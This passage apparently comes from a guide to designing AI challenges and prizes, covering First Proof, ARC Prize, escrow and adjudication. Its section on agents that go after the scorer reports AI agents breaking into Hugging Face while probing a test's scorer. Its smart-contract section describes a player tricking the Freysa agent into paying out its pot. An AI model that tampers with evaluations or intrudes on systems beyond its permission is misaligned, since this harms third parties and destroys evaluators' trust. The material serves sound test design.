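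Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey co-written by people who had built one of the systems, points out that no single system solved all seven. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six for $3,186. It is a harness, built by a team mostly from ETH Zurich, in which several models check and improve ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved five for $117. A harness from UCLA also solved five, and a Princeton harness solved one.

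### What the second batch left open

The rules for technical failures were less precise than the rules for grading. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on Problem 6 because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers continued past its time limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem, which was finally rated essentially flawless, came from "a separate retry", according to a note on timings by Abouzaid and colleagues. The difference may be innocent, since the organisers called ChatGPT directly, while ProofCouncil's code managed its own calls. But if a prize had required seven correct solutions, the missing retry could have cost ProofCouncil the money. A better rule would give every system up to, say, three retries for any call that ends in a server error.

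The confusion also affected the reported scores. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil "six or seven" and attributed the uncertainty to the unclear line between minor and major revisions. The published verdicts show six, and the system's developers claim six in *ProofCouncil* (2026). But First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems in the next batch, two more than before, which implies seven. The organisers may have counted Problem 6, because they had written that ProofCouncil would plausibly have earned the top rating on it without the server errors. That is a reasonable guess about the system's ability, but a pass rule should not let the score depend on such a guess.

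The grading was also only partly blind. Referees didn't know which system had written a solution, but the editors who combined their reports into a single verdict did. The editors published the reports and their own reasoning, so an outsider can look for favouritism. Keeping the names from the editors until the verdicts were final would have been simple.

That would also have reduced the potential conflict of interest from the funding. The first batch had no funding, but for the second the organisers asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they were considering. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, though Anthropic did not enter. The donations funded the creation of problems and the assessment of solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, but did not pay the editors or directors. OpenAI therefore helped to pay the people who graded its model, though they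 had no easy way to favour it in return.

Requiring models to be public narrowed the claim under test. Castelvecchi reports that the rule excluded Aletheia, Google's mathematics system, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company hadn't released. The organisers had good reason for the rule, since they wanted to inform people about systems they could use. But a challenger who had bet that "no AI can solve this problem" couldn't cite the second batch's three unsolved problems as support.

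### Penalties for wrong answers

The third batch ran from 2 to 5 October 2026 under similar rules, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and the models behind them. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which reproduces them from the organisers' report.

| System | Models it uses | Problems solved, out of 10 |
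|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra. Because the problems and the scoring had both changed, the rise from six to nine is not a reliable measure of progress, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches.

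The main change in scoring was a penalty for wrong answers, since checking a bad proof wastes an expert's time. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A system with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so it should answer only when q is above one half. Siege declined five problems, but the headline count of solved problems gives no credit for declining.

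The choice between the two measures could change the ranking. If each solved problem earned one point and every other submission lost one, Siege would score 3 − 2 = 1, and MerLean, if it answered all ten problems, would score 4 − 6 = −2. The real scores were less extreme, but a challenger who pays for the best result has to say beforehand which measure decides it.

First Proof publishes each batch once it has finished, so anyone can inspect the problems, but they can no longer serve as a sealed test. *Continual Graph Memory* reports a later run of another system on the same ten problems. In that run, a language model compared the results with the published answers and nobody refereed the proofs, so the grades aren't comparable with the referees' scores.

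### Using a sealed test more than once

New research problems are expensive, so most organisers reuse their questions and must keep them secret for longer. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set and practise on it. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the developers' servers. It uses the private set, which only a few trusted people can see, to decide the prize competition.

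ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the semi-private puzzles, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also turns off web search, in case a model's queries put the puzzles online. First Proof could restrict internet use less, because its problems had to stay secret only until the test was over.

To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares a model's scores on the public and semi-private sets and treats a narrowing gap as a warning. This makes sense for the first version of the puzzles, where the public set is easier, because a leak of the semi-private puzzles would raise scores on them towards the public scores. ARC Prize says the public set is harder in ARC-AGI-3, the current version. A leak there would push the semi-private scores further above the public ones, so the warning sign is a widening gap.

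ARC Prize also uses this comparison as a check before verifying an outside team's score. For ARC-AGI-3, the public and semi-private scores may differ by up to 15 percentage points. This limit is loose for weak systems. A system that scores 1% on the public set and 15% on the semi-private set would pass, even though the difference might come entirely from leaked puzzles.

Outside teams that want a verified score submit open-source code. ARC Prize inspects it for unknown connections, swaps in the hidden puzzles and runs it for up to 12 hours. ARC Prize alone chooses which teams to verify. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the policy, but not individual results. If ARC Prize suspects cheating, its board takes the panel's advice and then decides what to do.

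These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but ARC Prize polices its own compliance with them. Its policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, and outside teams face the same limit on running costs. By ARC Prize's own figures, the 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra it reported in September 2026 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. The cap may date from older puzzles that cost less to run, and nothing suggests that ARC Prize meant to favour OpenAI. Still, an outside team that had trimmed its system to fit the limit could fairly complain, and ARC Prize would judge the complaint.

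### Fixing the harness before the scores are known

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came after a public disagreement about ARC Prize's standard harness. In July 2026, OpenAI had complained that the harness made its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look worse than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

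OpenAI argued that customers use its models with these memory features switched on, so a test without them measures a setup nobody uses. ARC Prize replied that the standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve a game, and that a future general intelligence should manage with it. Using the same simple harness for everyone also makes comparisons between companies fair.

Both arguments are reasonable, because the right harness for comparing models differs from the right one for finding out what an AI system can do. ARC Prize now reports both scores with clear labels, which works for a leaderboard, but a prize needs a single result. If prize money had depended on a pass mark between the two scores, whoever chose the harness after seeing the scores would have decided whether Astra won.

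The pass rule should also account for the choice of settings. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's memory features, the level hardly mattered, and every score fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, and Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than at low effort. An entrant who may try all six levels and submit the best result has six attempts, so the rule should either fix the level or set the pass mark to allow for six attempts.

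### Who has seen the questions, and whether they are right

A test is also not sealed if someone with a stake in the result has access to the problems or solutions. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for it and has access to some of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the test, has all the solutions. A computer can check the answers, which are numbers or short expressions. This makes grading easy, but it also makes the problems convenient for training, since a developer can automatically reward a model for each correct answer.

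OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't show that it trained on them, but outsiders can't rule that out. A high score by an OpenAI model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score by a model from a rival that hasn't seen the problems. The simplest protection is a contract that gives the funder no access to the test. If it is too late for that, the organiser can set aside questions the funder has never seen and count only those towards the prize.

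Sealed questions can also be wrong, and few people can notice the errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. A hash would not have revealed them, because it only shows whether the questions and answers have changed.

Even a few errors in the hidden tests can decide a prize. Under the rule that requires 15 successes in 20 bugs, a system that fixes 80% of bugs has an 80% chance of winning. If two of the tests are faulty and reject every correct fix, the system must succeed on 15 of the remaining 18, and its chance drops to 50%. The entrant would see only a narrow loss and couldn't know that the test was at fault until someone unsealed it.

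Organisers can catch many errors before the test. In First Proof's second batch, an expert referee checked every human solution, and the authors revised some as a result. For errors found later, the rules need a procedure that doesn't depend on who benefits. An outside expert could examine a disputed question without seeing any entrant's result on it. If the expert finds the question faulty, the adjudicator replaces it for everyone with the next one on the reserve list. The challenger shouldn't be able to withdraw questions on its own, because it could then drop the ones an entrant got right.

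### Testing when neither side trusts the other

A developer may not want to hand over its model, and a challenger may not want to hand over its questions. One way round this is for the entrant to submit code, which an outside body runs on a machine with no internet connection, so the questions never leave that machine. ARC Prize's competition comes closest to this among the tests described here. But the entrant has to hand over a working copy of the whole system, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't do with their leading models.

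The usual alternative is for the outside body to send questions to the developer's servers, as First Proof did and as ARC Prize does with its semi-private set. The model stays secret, but the developer receives the questions. The organiser has to trust the developer to delete them, to run the registered model and to ensure that nobody helps it. If each question is used only once, a developer that keeps the questions gains nothing from them in the next test. A short time limit is also useful, because using questions only once doesn't stop interference during the test.

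A secure enclave could in principle protect both secrets. It is a sealed-off part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer and the challenger first agree on a test program and inspect it. The chip then produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. Once both sides have checked the certificate, the developer sends in the model and the challenger sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

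In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind and ran standard safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. This showed that the method can work, but no developer had a secret to lose because the model was already public. A contest between a leading company and a determined sceptic would be a harder test. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program they had agreed on, since a badly written program could leak the questions through its output. The largest models also need many chips, all of which would have to be protected. For now, a challenger with a modest budget is better off using fresh questions once.

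### Agents that go after the scorer

All these arrangements guard against people, but an AI agent with tools can interfere with a test by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. So hiding the answers isn't enough if the agent can reach the scorer.

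It is safest to score the work on a separate machine after the agent has stopped, using only the output that the adjudicator copies across. First Proof's procedure has this effect, because the organisers collected the finished solutions and human referees graded them later. ARC-AGI-3 scores the agent on its moves in a game, but OpenAI notes that models don't learn how the scoring works and can't see their score as they play. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs, and found no evidence that it tried to break out.

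The pass rule has to cover attempts to tamper with the scorer before any occur. Otherwise the entrant can argue that the agent gave the right answers anyway, or that nobody told it to attack anything, and the challenger will have to make up a rule while its own money is at stake. It is simpler to state at the start that an agent fails the test if it tampers with the scorer or tries to, whatever its answers and whether or not the entrant intended it. The adjudicator can apply this rule only with a complete record of what the agent did, kept on a machine that the agent can't alter.

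## Putting the prize money in escrow

A sealed test and a complete record can show that an entrant won, but they don't guarantee that the entrant gets paid. If the sceptic behind the bug-fixing prize keeps the $50,000 in a personal account, it may be gone by the time somebody's system fixes 15 bugs. An escrow holder, such as a law firm or a bank, would receive the money before the test begins.

### How an escrow works

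The challenger and the escrow holder sign an agreement before the challenge opens. The challenger deposits the whole prize, and the holder publishes the amount it has received and the terms on which it will pay. In a house sale, the buyer and the seller both agree to the escrow terms, but the winner of a public challenge cannot do so in advance because nobody yet knows who it will be. The challenger and the holder could therefore agree to return the money to the challenger. To prevent this, the agreement should bar them from changing or cancelling it between themselves, and give any registered entrant the right to enforce it.

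To release the money, the holder needs a document, usually a signed certificate that names the winner. The holder checks the signature and the date but not whether the system fixed 15 bugs, and few banks or law firms would agree to check that. So the agreement has to specify who may sign the certificate and by when.

If nobody wins by the deadline, the holder returns the money to the challenger. But the deadline has to move if a run is still under way or an entry is waiting for a verdict. Otherwise, the challenger could get the money back by causing delays. A holder who receives conflicting instructions will normally keep the money until the parties settle or a court decides. The challenger should pay the holder's fees on top of the prize, because deducting them from the deposit would leave the winner with less than the advertised sum.

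### Four ways to release the money

Suppose an entrant's system fixes 16 of the 20 bugs, and the sceptic objects that two of the fixes don't count. Whether the entrant gets the $50,000 depends on the trigger, the event that allows the escrow holder to pay.

If the money can be released only when both parties sign a document, the sceptic can block payment by not signing, and the entrant can block a refund in the same way. But if the agreement returns the money to the sceptic on a fixed date, the sceptic only has to wait, and the entrant may settle for $20,000 rather than risk getting nothing.

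If a named adjudicator's certificate is enough to release the prize money, the sceptic can't block payment by refusing to consent. This is the best trigger for most challenges, as long as the sceptic isn't the adjudicator and can't replace one who gives unwelcome answers. If the sceptic signs the certificate, escrow protects only the winners the sceptic chooses to recognise. An adjudicator can also fall ill, resign or put off an awkward decision, so the agreement needs to name a substitute and set a time limit for the decision.

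The challenger has the least influence over an order from a court or an arbitrator (a private judge whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept). But an order can take months or years to get, and either side's legal fees could easily use up a large part of $50,000, so it makes more sense as a fallback than as the normal way to release the money.

A program could run the automated tests, count the successes and transfer the money without any signature when the count reaches 15. But the better version of the pass rule also needs the votes of three human reviewers. Somebody would have to enter those votes into the program, and that person would then control whether the money is paid.

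### Randi's million dollars

In its 2011 rules, the James Randi Educational Foundation refused to "deposit the Prize in escrow, display it in cash", or produce it in any other way before a test. It said it kept at least $1 million with a New York investment firm, in securities it could sell quickly, and it offered proof of the account on its website. At the formal test, an independent person would hold a certified check for $10,000 and hand it over at once if the entrant succeeded. The foundation promised to pay the other $990,000 within ten days.

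An outsider would have held 1% of the prize. The account showed that the foundation could pay on the day somebody checked, but the foundation could still sell the securities and spend the proceeds. If it had gone bankrupt, its creditors would also have had a claim on the securities. A true escrow would have prevented the foundation from spending the prize and removed most of the risk from creditors, but it would also have tied up a million dollars for years for a formal test that had never taken place. Putting the whole prize in escrow only when an entrant passed the preliminary test would have been cheaper, and because nobody had passed, it would have cost the foundation nothing.

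The rules also made entrants give up their legal claims against the foundation, except that entrants who had passed the formal test kept the claims they needed to enforce payment. If an entrant believed she had passed and the foundation disagreed, she would first have had to persuade a court that the exception applied to her. Escrow wouldn't have helped her unless someone other than the foundation certified the result.

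A challenger can offer better proof of funds than a statement on a website. The Human Rights Foundation's *Finney Prize* rewards work that makes Bitcoin "a better tool for freedom". The foundation set aside 33 bitcoins at a public address, where anyone can check the balance. But a committee nominates the winners, and whoever controls the address can still move the coins.

### A prize whose funder collapsed

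In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed the fund's estimates and how far an entrant had to move them. One estimate was a 15% chance that, if anyone developed artificial general intelligence by 2070, loss of control over it would wipe out humanity or drastically reduce its potential. Analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Even if no entry moved the fund's estimates far enough, it would award at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, a total of $195,000.

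For this claim, the fund had to be the judge, because only it could say whether it had changed its mind. Its decisions were final, and it wouldn't explain why an entry had lost. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would admit to a mistake. As a check, a company called Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to look for entrants whom the fund had wrongly passed over. But for the largest prizes, the panel could help only one entrant per question, and the guaranteed award was $200,000, even if the entrant deserved $1.5 million.

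FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, before the contest's closing date of 23 December, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote in a personal note that payment now seemed "very unlikely", and the Future Fund apparently paid entrants nothing. He encouraged them to save their work for a contest that another funder, Open Philanthropy, would hold the next year. Open Philanthropy (2023) accepted anything first posted since 23 September 2022. It planned to split $225,000 among six winners, and it later chose the six. The total was less than half of a single $500,000 prize in the original contest, and entrants had to persuade new judges.

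If the fund had put even the guaranteed $195,000 in escrow on the opening day, an outside holder would have had the money when FTX failed. The entrants might still have faced a legal fight, since a US bankruptcy court can sometimes order the return of money that an insolvent company gave away in the previous two years. But they would have been much better off than they were with a promise from a fund that had no staff left. The entrants had also agreed that FTX's philanthropic arm wouldn't be liable for damages connected with the prizes.

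Escrow would not have reduced the fund's control over the result, because the escrow holder could only have learned whether an entry had moved an estimate from 15% to 7% by asking the fund.

### Bets with a standing holder

In a bet, either side may have to pay, so each needs protection from the other. The blogger jefftk compares three arrangements in *Long Term Bets*. People who trust each other can confirm the terms by email. If there is more money or less trust, both can pay into one investment account, although one of them might still cheat or disappear. When trust is very low, jefftk thinks the best choice is Long Bets, a service the non-profit Long Now Foundation has run since 2002.

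The Long Bets rules require each side to stake at least $200 and pay it when they make the bet. The foundation treats the money as a donation and invests it. It keeps half of the growth, and the rest of the money eventually goes to the winner's chosen charity. Gwern points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that there is also a $50 fee for publishing a prediction. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the service, explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that paying charities avoids the laws against wagering, and that the foundation's share of the growth covers the cost of judging bets later.

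Business Insider reports that the foundation both holds the money and decides who wins. Neither side can therefore take back its stake or declare itself the winner. Combining these roles is less worrying here than in a challenge, because the foundation keeps the same share whoever wins.

But putting the money in escrow doesn't make the claim any clearer. In the service's first bet, *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could pass for a human in a text conversation. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) leaves the detailed rules and procedures to a committee, so the outcome could depend on choices the committee makes long after both men have paid.

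Long Bets is also a poor fit for a challenge that anyone can enter, because the winnings go to charity. An entrant who spent $10,000 on computing couldn't recover it by winning.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, named no one to hold the money for their December 2024 bet. They bet on whether AI systems would be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do eight, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

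Each man has also pledged to donate his own stake to a charity of his choice if he wins. Brundage will therefore give away $20,000 in either case and has almost no financial reason to deny that he lost. This is a clever substitute for escrow between two people with public reputations, although only those reputations would make either of them pay. It wouldn't work for a prize, because entrants need a reason to do the work. The bet's arrangements for judging are less secure. The two have to agree on a panel of judges, who will have "broad discretion", and the terms don't provide for what happens if they can't agree on one.

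### Prize insurance

A challenger who can't spare the full prize can insure it instead, as golf tournaments often do when they offer a car for a hole in one. The challenger pays a premium, and the insurer pays the prize if somebody wins. To break even, the insurer must charge at least the prize multiplied by the chance that someone wins it. With 50 mediocre entrants, the $50,000 bug-fixing prize would have a 65% chance of a lucky winner, so the premium would be at least $32,500. Adding the second test would cut the minimum to about $1,000.

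A real insurer would probably charge much more, because it doesn't have the long records for a model due out next month that it has for golf shots.

An insurer has more money to pay the prize than the challenger does, but it also has its own reason to find fault with a winning entry. It might require unbroken video of every run and refuse to pay if ten minutes are missing, even though the entrant met the pass rule. The challenger might then be unable to pay the prize. To avoid this, the insurer should agree beforehand to accept the adjudicator's certificate as final and to pay the escrow holder directly.

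### Money held by software

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program can hold digital money and transfer it when a coded condition is met. In November 2024 an AI agent called Freysa controlled a pot of money held this way, with instructions never to give it away, and players paid to send messages trying to persuade it to. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. The winner convinced the agent that "approveTransfer", its function for paying money out, was for accepting money, and then offered a $100 donation. The agent called the function, which sent the winner the whole pot, worth $47,316.

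The players had supplied most of that money. The first message cost $10 and the price rose by 0.78% with each one, so the last cost about $420 and all 482 together cost about $53,000. The pot received 70% of the fees and the developers kept 30%, or roughly $16,000. (The Decoder gives the average price as $418.93, but by this formula that is about the price of the last message, and the average was about $110.) The developers therefore stood to lose little of their own money if somebody won, though they would have earned more from a longer game.

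Freysa needed no adjudicator because the test was whether someone could persuade the agent to pay, and everyone could see when the money moved. Few claims about AI can be tested this way. A contract can't detect whether a model has given dangerous biological advice or fixed the cause of a bug, so people have to report the result to it.

*Be Aware*, a page from the betting service Paradox, says that three out of five people must approve each score before it goes on the blockchain. It also warns that four out of seven administrators can change the contract and could use this power to drain users' funds. Freysa may have had a similar weak point. A large language model runs on ordinary servers, so some account had to pass its decision to the contract, and whoever controlled that account could presumably have released the pot or withheld it. The code of Freysa's contract was public, so a careful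 player could look for such powers before paying.

A contract can also specify what happens if nobody wins. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, an unsigned summary of the project, the game could end without a winner if, after 1,500 attempts, an hour passed without a new message. The whole pot would then go to the players, with 10% for the last player and the rest split among all of them in proportion to the number of messages they had sent.

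Other contracts rely on the owner to close the contest. CodeHawks' *Centralization*, a reviewer's report on the code of a prize-pot contract, found that only the owner could close a contest and distribute the money left in it. Nothing forced the owner to do so, and the people entitled to the money had no other way to get it. CodeHawks' *Centralization risk for trusted owners* (2024) adds that the owner might misappropriate the funds or lose access to the account. Entrants would have had to trust the challenger about as much under this contract as they would with only a promise.

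Faulty code can also lose the money for good. The writer Molly White describes how, in 2022, a hacker took about $320 million from Wormhole, a service that connects blockchains, and notes that there was no "undo". For most prizes, a law firm's bank account and a clear certificate are safer.

### A model release clause

The clause below is for a $100,000 prize with a single winner. It works only if the adjudicator and the reserve adjudicator are independent of the challenger, because the escrow holder relies on their decision to pay out the prize.

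The hardest part to draft is the default outcome, which applies if there is no ruling. If the money went back to the challenger, a challenger who expected to lose could gain by withholding logs or not answering the adjudicators' questions. Weak entrants would have a reason to obstruct a ruling if the money went to them. The clause therefore pays the entrant's costs and sends the rest to a charity. The rules should name the charity at the start, and neither side should control it.

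> The challenger has paid the $100,000 prize to the holder, and has paid the fees of the holder and both adjudicators separately. The challenger may not withdraw the prize, and nobody may change these terms without the written consent of every registered entrant. Entries close on 30 June 2027. Within 30 days of receiving an entry, the adjudicator sends the holder, the challenger and the entrant a signed ruling on whether it met the pass rule. If the adjudicator does not rule in time, for any reason, the reserve adjudicator has a further 30 days. If the reserve adjudicator does not rule either, the entry lapses. The earliest entry to meet the pass rule, by date of submission, wins. The holder pays the winner within ten days of the ruling, or of the last decision still due on an earlier entry, and does not need the challenger's consent. If nobody has won by 30 September 2027, the holder returns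 the prize to the challenger unless an entry has lapsed. If one has, the holder repays the documented costs of each entrant whose entry lapsed, up to $20,000 in total, and gives the rest to the charity named in the rules. Any interest goes to the charity in that case, and otherwise to whoever receives the prize. The holder may depart from these terms only if a court, or the arbitrator named in the rules, orders it to.

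## Choosing who decides whether an entry has won

The escrow clause pays on an adjudicator's signed ruling, so it matters a great deal who appoints the adjudicator. In the bug-fixing prize, someone must choose the three reviewers who judge the fixes that pass the automated tests. The sceptic could review the fixes alone, appoint three friends, share the choice with the entrant or hand the decision to an outside body.

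### Leaving it to a machine

The easiest way to judge entries is with a program. Once somebody has written the tests for 20 bugs, running them takes minutes, and the result doesn't depend on who runs them. Mathematicians have a much stricter option in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person has read in full. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its library of mathematics certified that the proof was correct. They also had to certify that the code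 stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly, because Lean checks a proof only against the exact statement it is given. When a proof checker is used, somebody therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the millions of lines of proof.

The written argument can also differ from the one the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as both a paper and a Lean file. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the two. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The entry would have failed under a rule that required a paper and a Lean check of the paper's argument, even though the result is probably right.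 A challenger can avoid this by writing the statement in Lean, publishing it with the rules, and paying for the first proof of exactly that statement.

Most claims about AI can't be expressed in Lean. Language models can judge looser claims, and companies use them to judge jailbreaks, but the models have to interpret the rule, and entrants can try to fool them.

### Challengers who judge alone

In April 2024, Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong about a different puzzle from the binary-tree one. He had said that GPTs, the type of model behind ChatGPT, would never manage long chains of symbolic steps. His *GPTs dumb* defines the puzzle as a row of tokens, each the letter A or B with a hash sign on one side. When the hash signs of two neighbours face each other, the tokens vanish if the letters match and swap places if they don't. The solver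 repeats this until nothing more can change. To win, an entrant had to write a prompt that got an existing model to solve at least 45 of 50 random 12-token rows.

XAGI Labs' *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge* reports that success rates rose from 10% to over 90% within 48 hours. Taelin conceded, named the winner, and published the winning prompt and the program for testing it. His announcement doesn't document payment of the $10,000.

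Taelin had plenty of formal control. He ran the official test, kept the testing program private until the deadline, and changed the entry procedure while the challenge was open. He first let entrants send him prompts on Twitter, then required them to post a hash of each prompt below the rules. The hashes showed who had written what and when, and after the deadline anyone could run a prompt and count the correct answers. If Taelin had denied that the winning prompt worked, others could easily have proved him wrong. But in the binary-tree challenge, he and the entrant disagreed about whether a prompt gave the AI too much help, which rerunning the prompt could not settle.

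A smaller prize in the same challenge went less smoothly. Taelin offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 rows, and asked entrants to run the test themselves and report the cost. An entrant called choltha won with a run that cost $2.76. Another, ismellpillows, had posted a hash before the deadline and reported 11 correct answers for $1.85. choltha replied that the test result had come after the deadline. ismellpillows quoted a rule that set a deadline only for the prompt, but did not pursue the matter. choltha also tested a third entrant's prompt and reported that it failed. The winner was by then judging rival entries, though nothing suggests bad faith.

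The Gambonanza challenge gives the judge more to interpret. vjeux forbids any "game-specific logic" in the entrant's code and lets the AI search the internet for how to build a chess optimizer, but not for strategies for this game. A prompt that tells the AI to protect its strongest piece might be general advice about chess or a hint about Gambonanza. vjeux may also switch to a similar game if models start to learn this one in training. Entrants send their evidence by email, so vjeux could reject an entry without the public seeing it. Only vjeux's reputation and wish to see somebody win would prevent an unfair ruling. An entrant can make an unfair ruling less likely by publishing the record of the run on the day they email it.

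In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an AI image generator could put the right things in the right places. The bet used five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would choose the model, and he would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of ten images was right "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide, but Alexander at first didn't use him.

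Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory based on three pictures from Google's Imagen. One prompt asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Because Imagen wouldn't draw people, he changed the farmer to a robot farmer, and he accepted a robot "wearing a little hat". In the same post, he refused to give an older model credit for a farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. He judged the model that would win him the bet more leniently than the one he thought had failed. He did this openly, so it was probably an honest mistake.

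The readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters whether each picture matched its prompt. Nine accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. Five rejected the llama because the bell looked like a globe or hung in the wrong place, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge judged that the pictures had not passed, although it said it expected models to pass soon. Alexander withdrew his claim and apologised to Vitor in a notice that Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* preserves.

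The bet then ran to its full term. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave a newer Google model four out of five, and Alexander later gave it three. Either score would have been enough to win, but Alexander couldn't reach Edwin Chen of Surge AI, who had done the earlier checks, so he decided to wait. In June 2025 ChatGPT got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, in a ruling that Alexander printed in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Alexander had published the pictures every time, so anyone who doubted his scoring could check it against them.

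### Panels that one side picks

Companies often appoint outsiders to judge their claims. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The contest's coordinators, who also mark the students' papers, graded DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions. A gold medal required 35 points, so either model would have dropped to silver if a grader had taken off one more point.

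OpenAI published its model's proofs, and nothing suggests that the medallists graded them generously. But the coordinators had the official marking scheme, had used it to mark hundreds of students' work, and had no need to please the company. A company that hires its own graders can also withhold a disappointing verdict, so the public mostly hears about the favourable ones.

A panel that the claimant chooses is more convincing when it publishes what it has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. It asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied about two weeks later. They had checked that the Lean version matched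 the problem, and they published its roughly one million lines. They didn't release the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Anyone who distrusts a panel chosen by OpenAI can still run the Lean code and read the statement it proves.

The reviewers in the bug-fixing prize have no such check. If the sceptic picks three people who think AI code is worthless, they may sincerely reject good fixes. An entrant who disagrees with a panel can go to court, as happened after judges rejected an entry in the businessman Mike Lindell's $5 million contest over election data. But that is a slow and expensive way to correct a bad choice of judges.

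### A million dollars and a two-year wait

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and also judges the solutions. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), only the institute can award a prize or change the rules. Its decisions are final, and it gives no explanation to people whose solutions it rejects. It keeps its deliberations private for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them.

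Much of the work happens outside the institute before it decides anything. A solution has to go through four steps:

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, publishes it.
2. At least two years pass, during which other mathematicians examine it rigorously.
3. Mathematicians in general accept it. The institute judges this from articles, conferences and awards, among other things.
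4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It reads their report and then decides.

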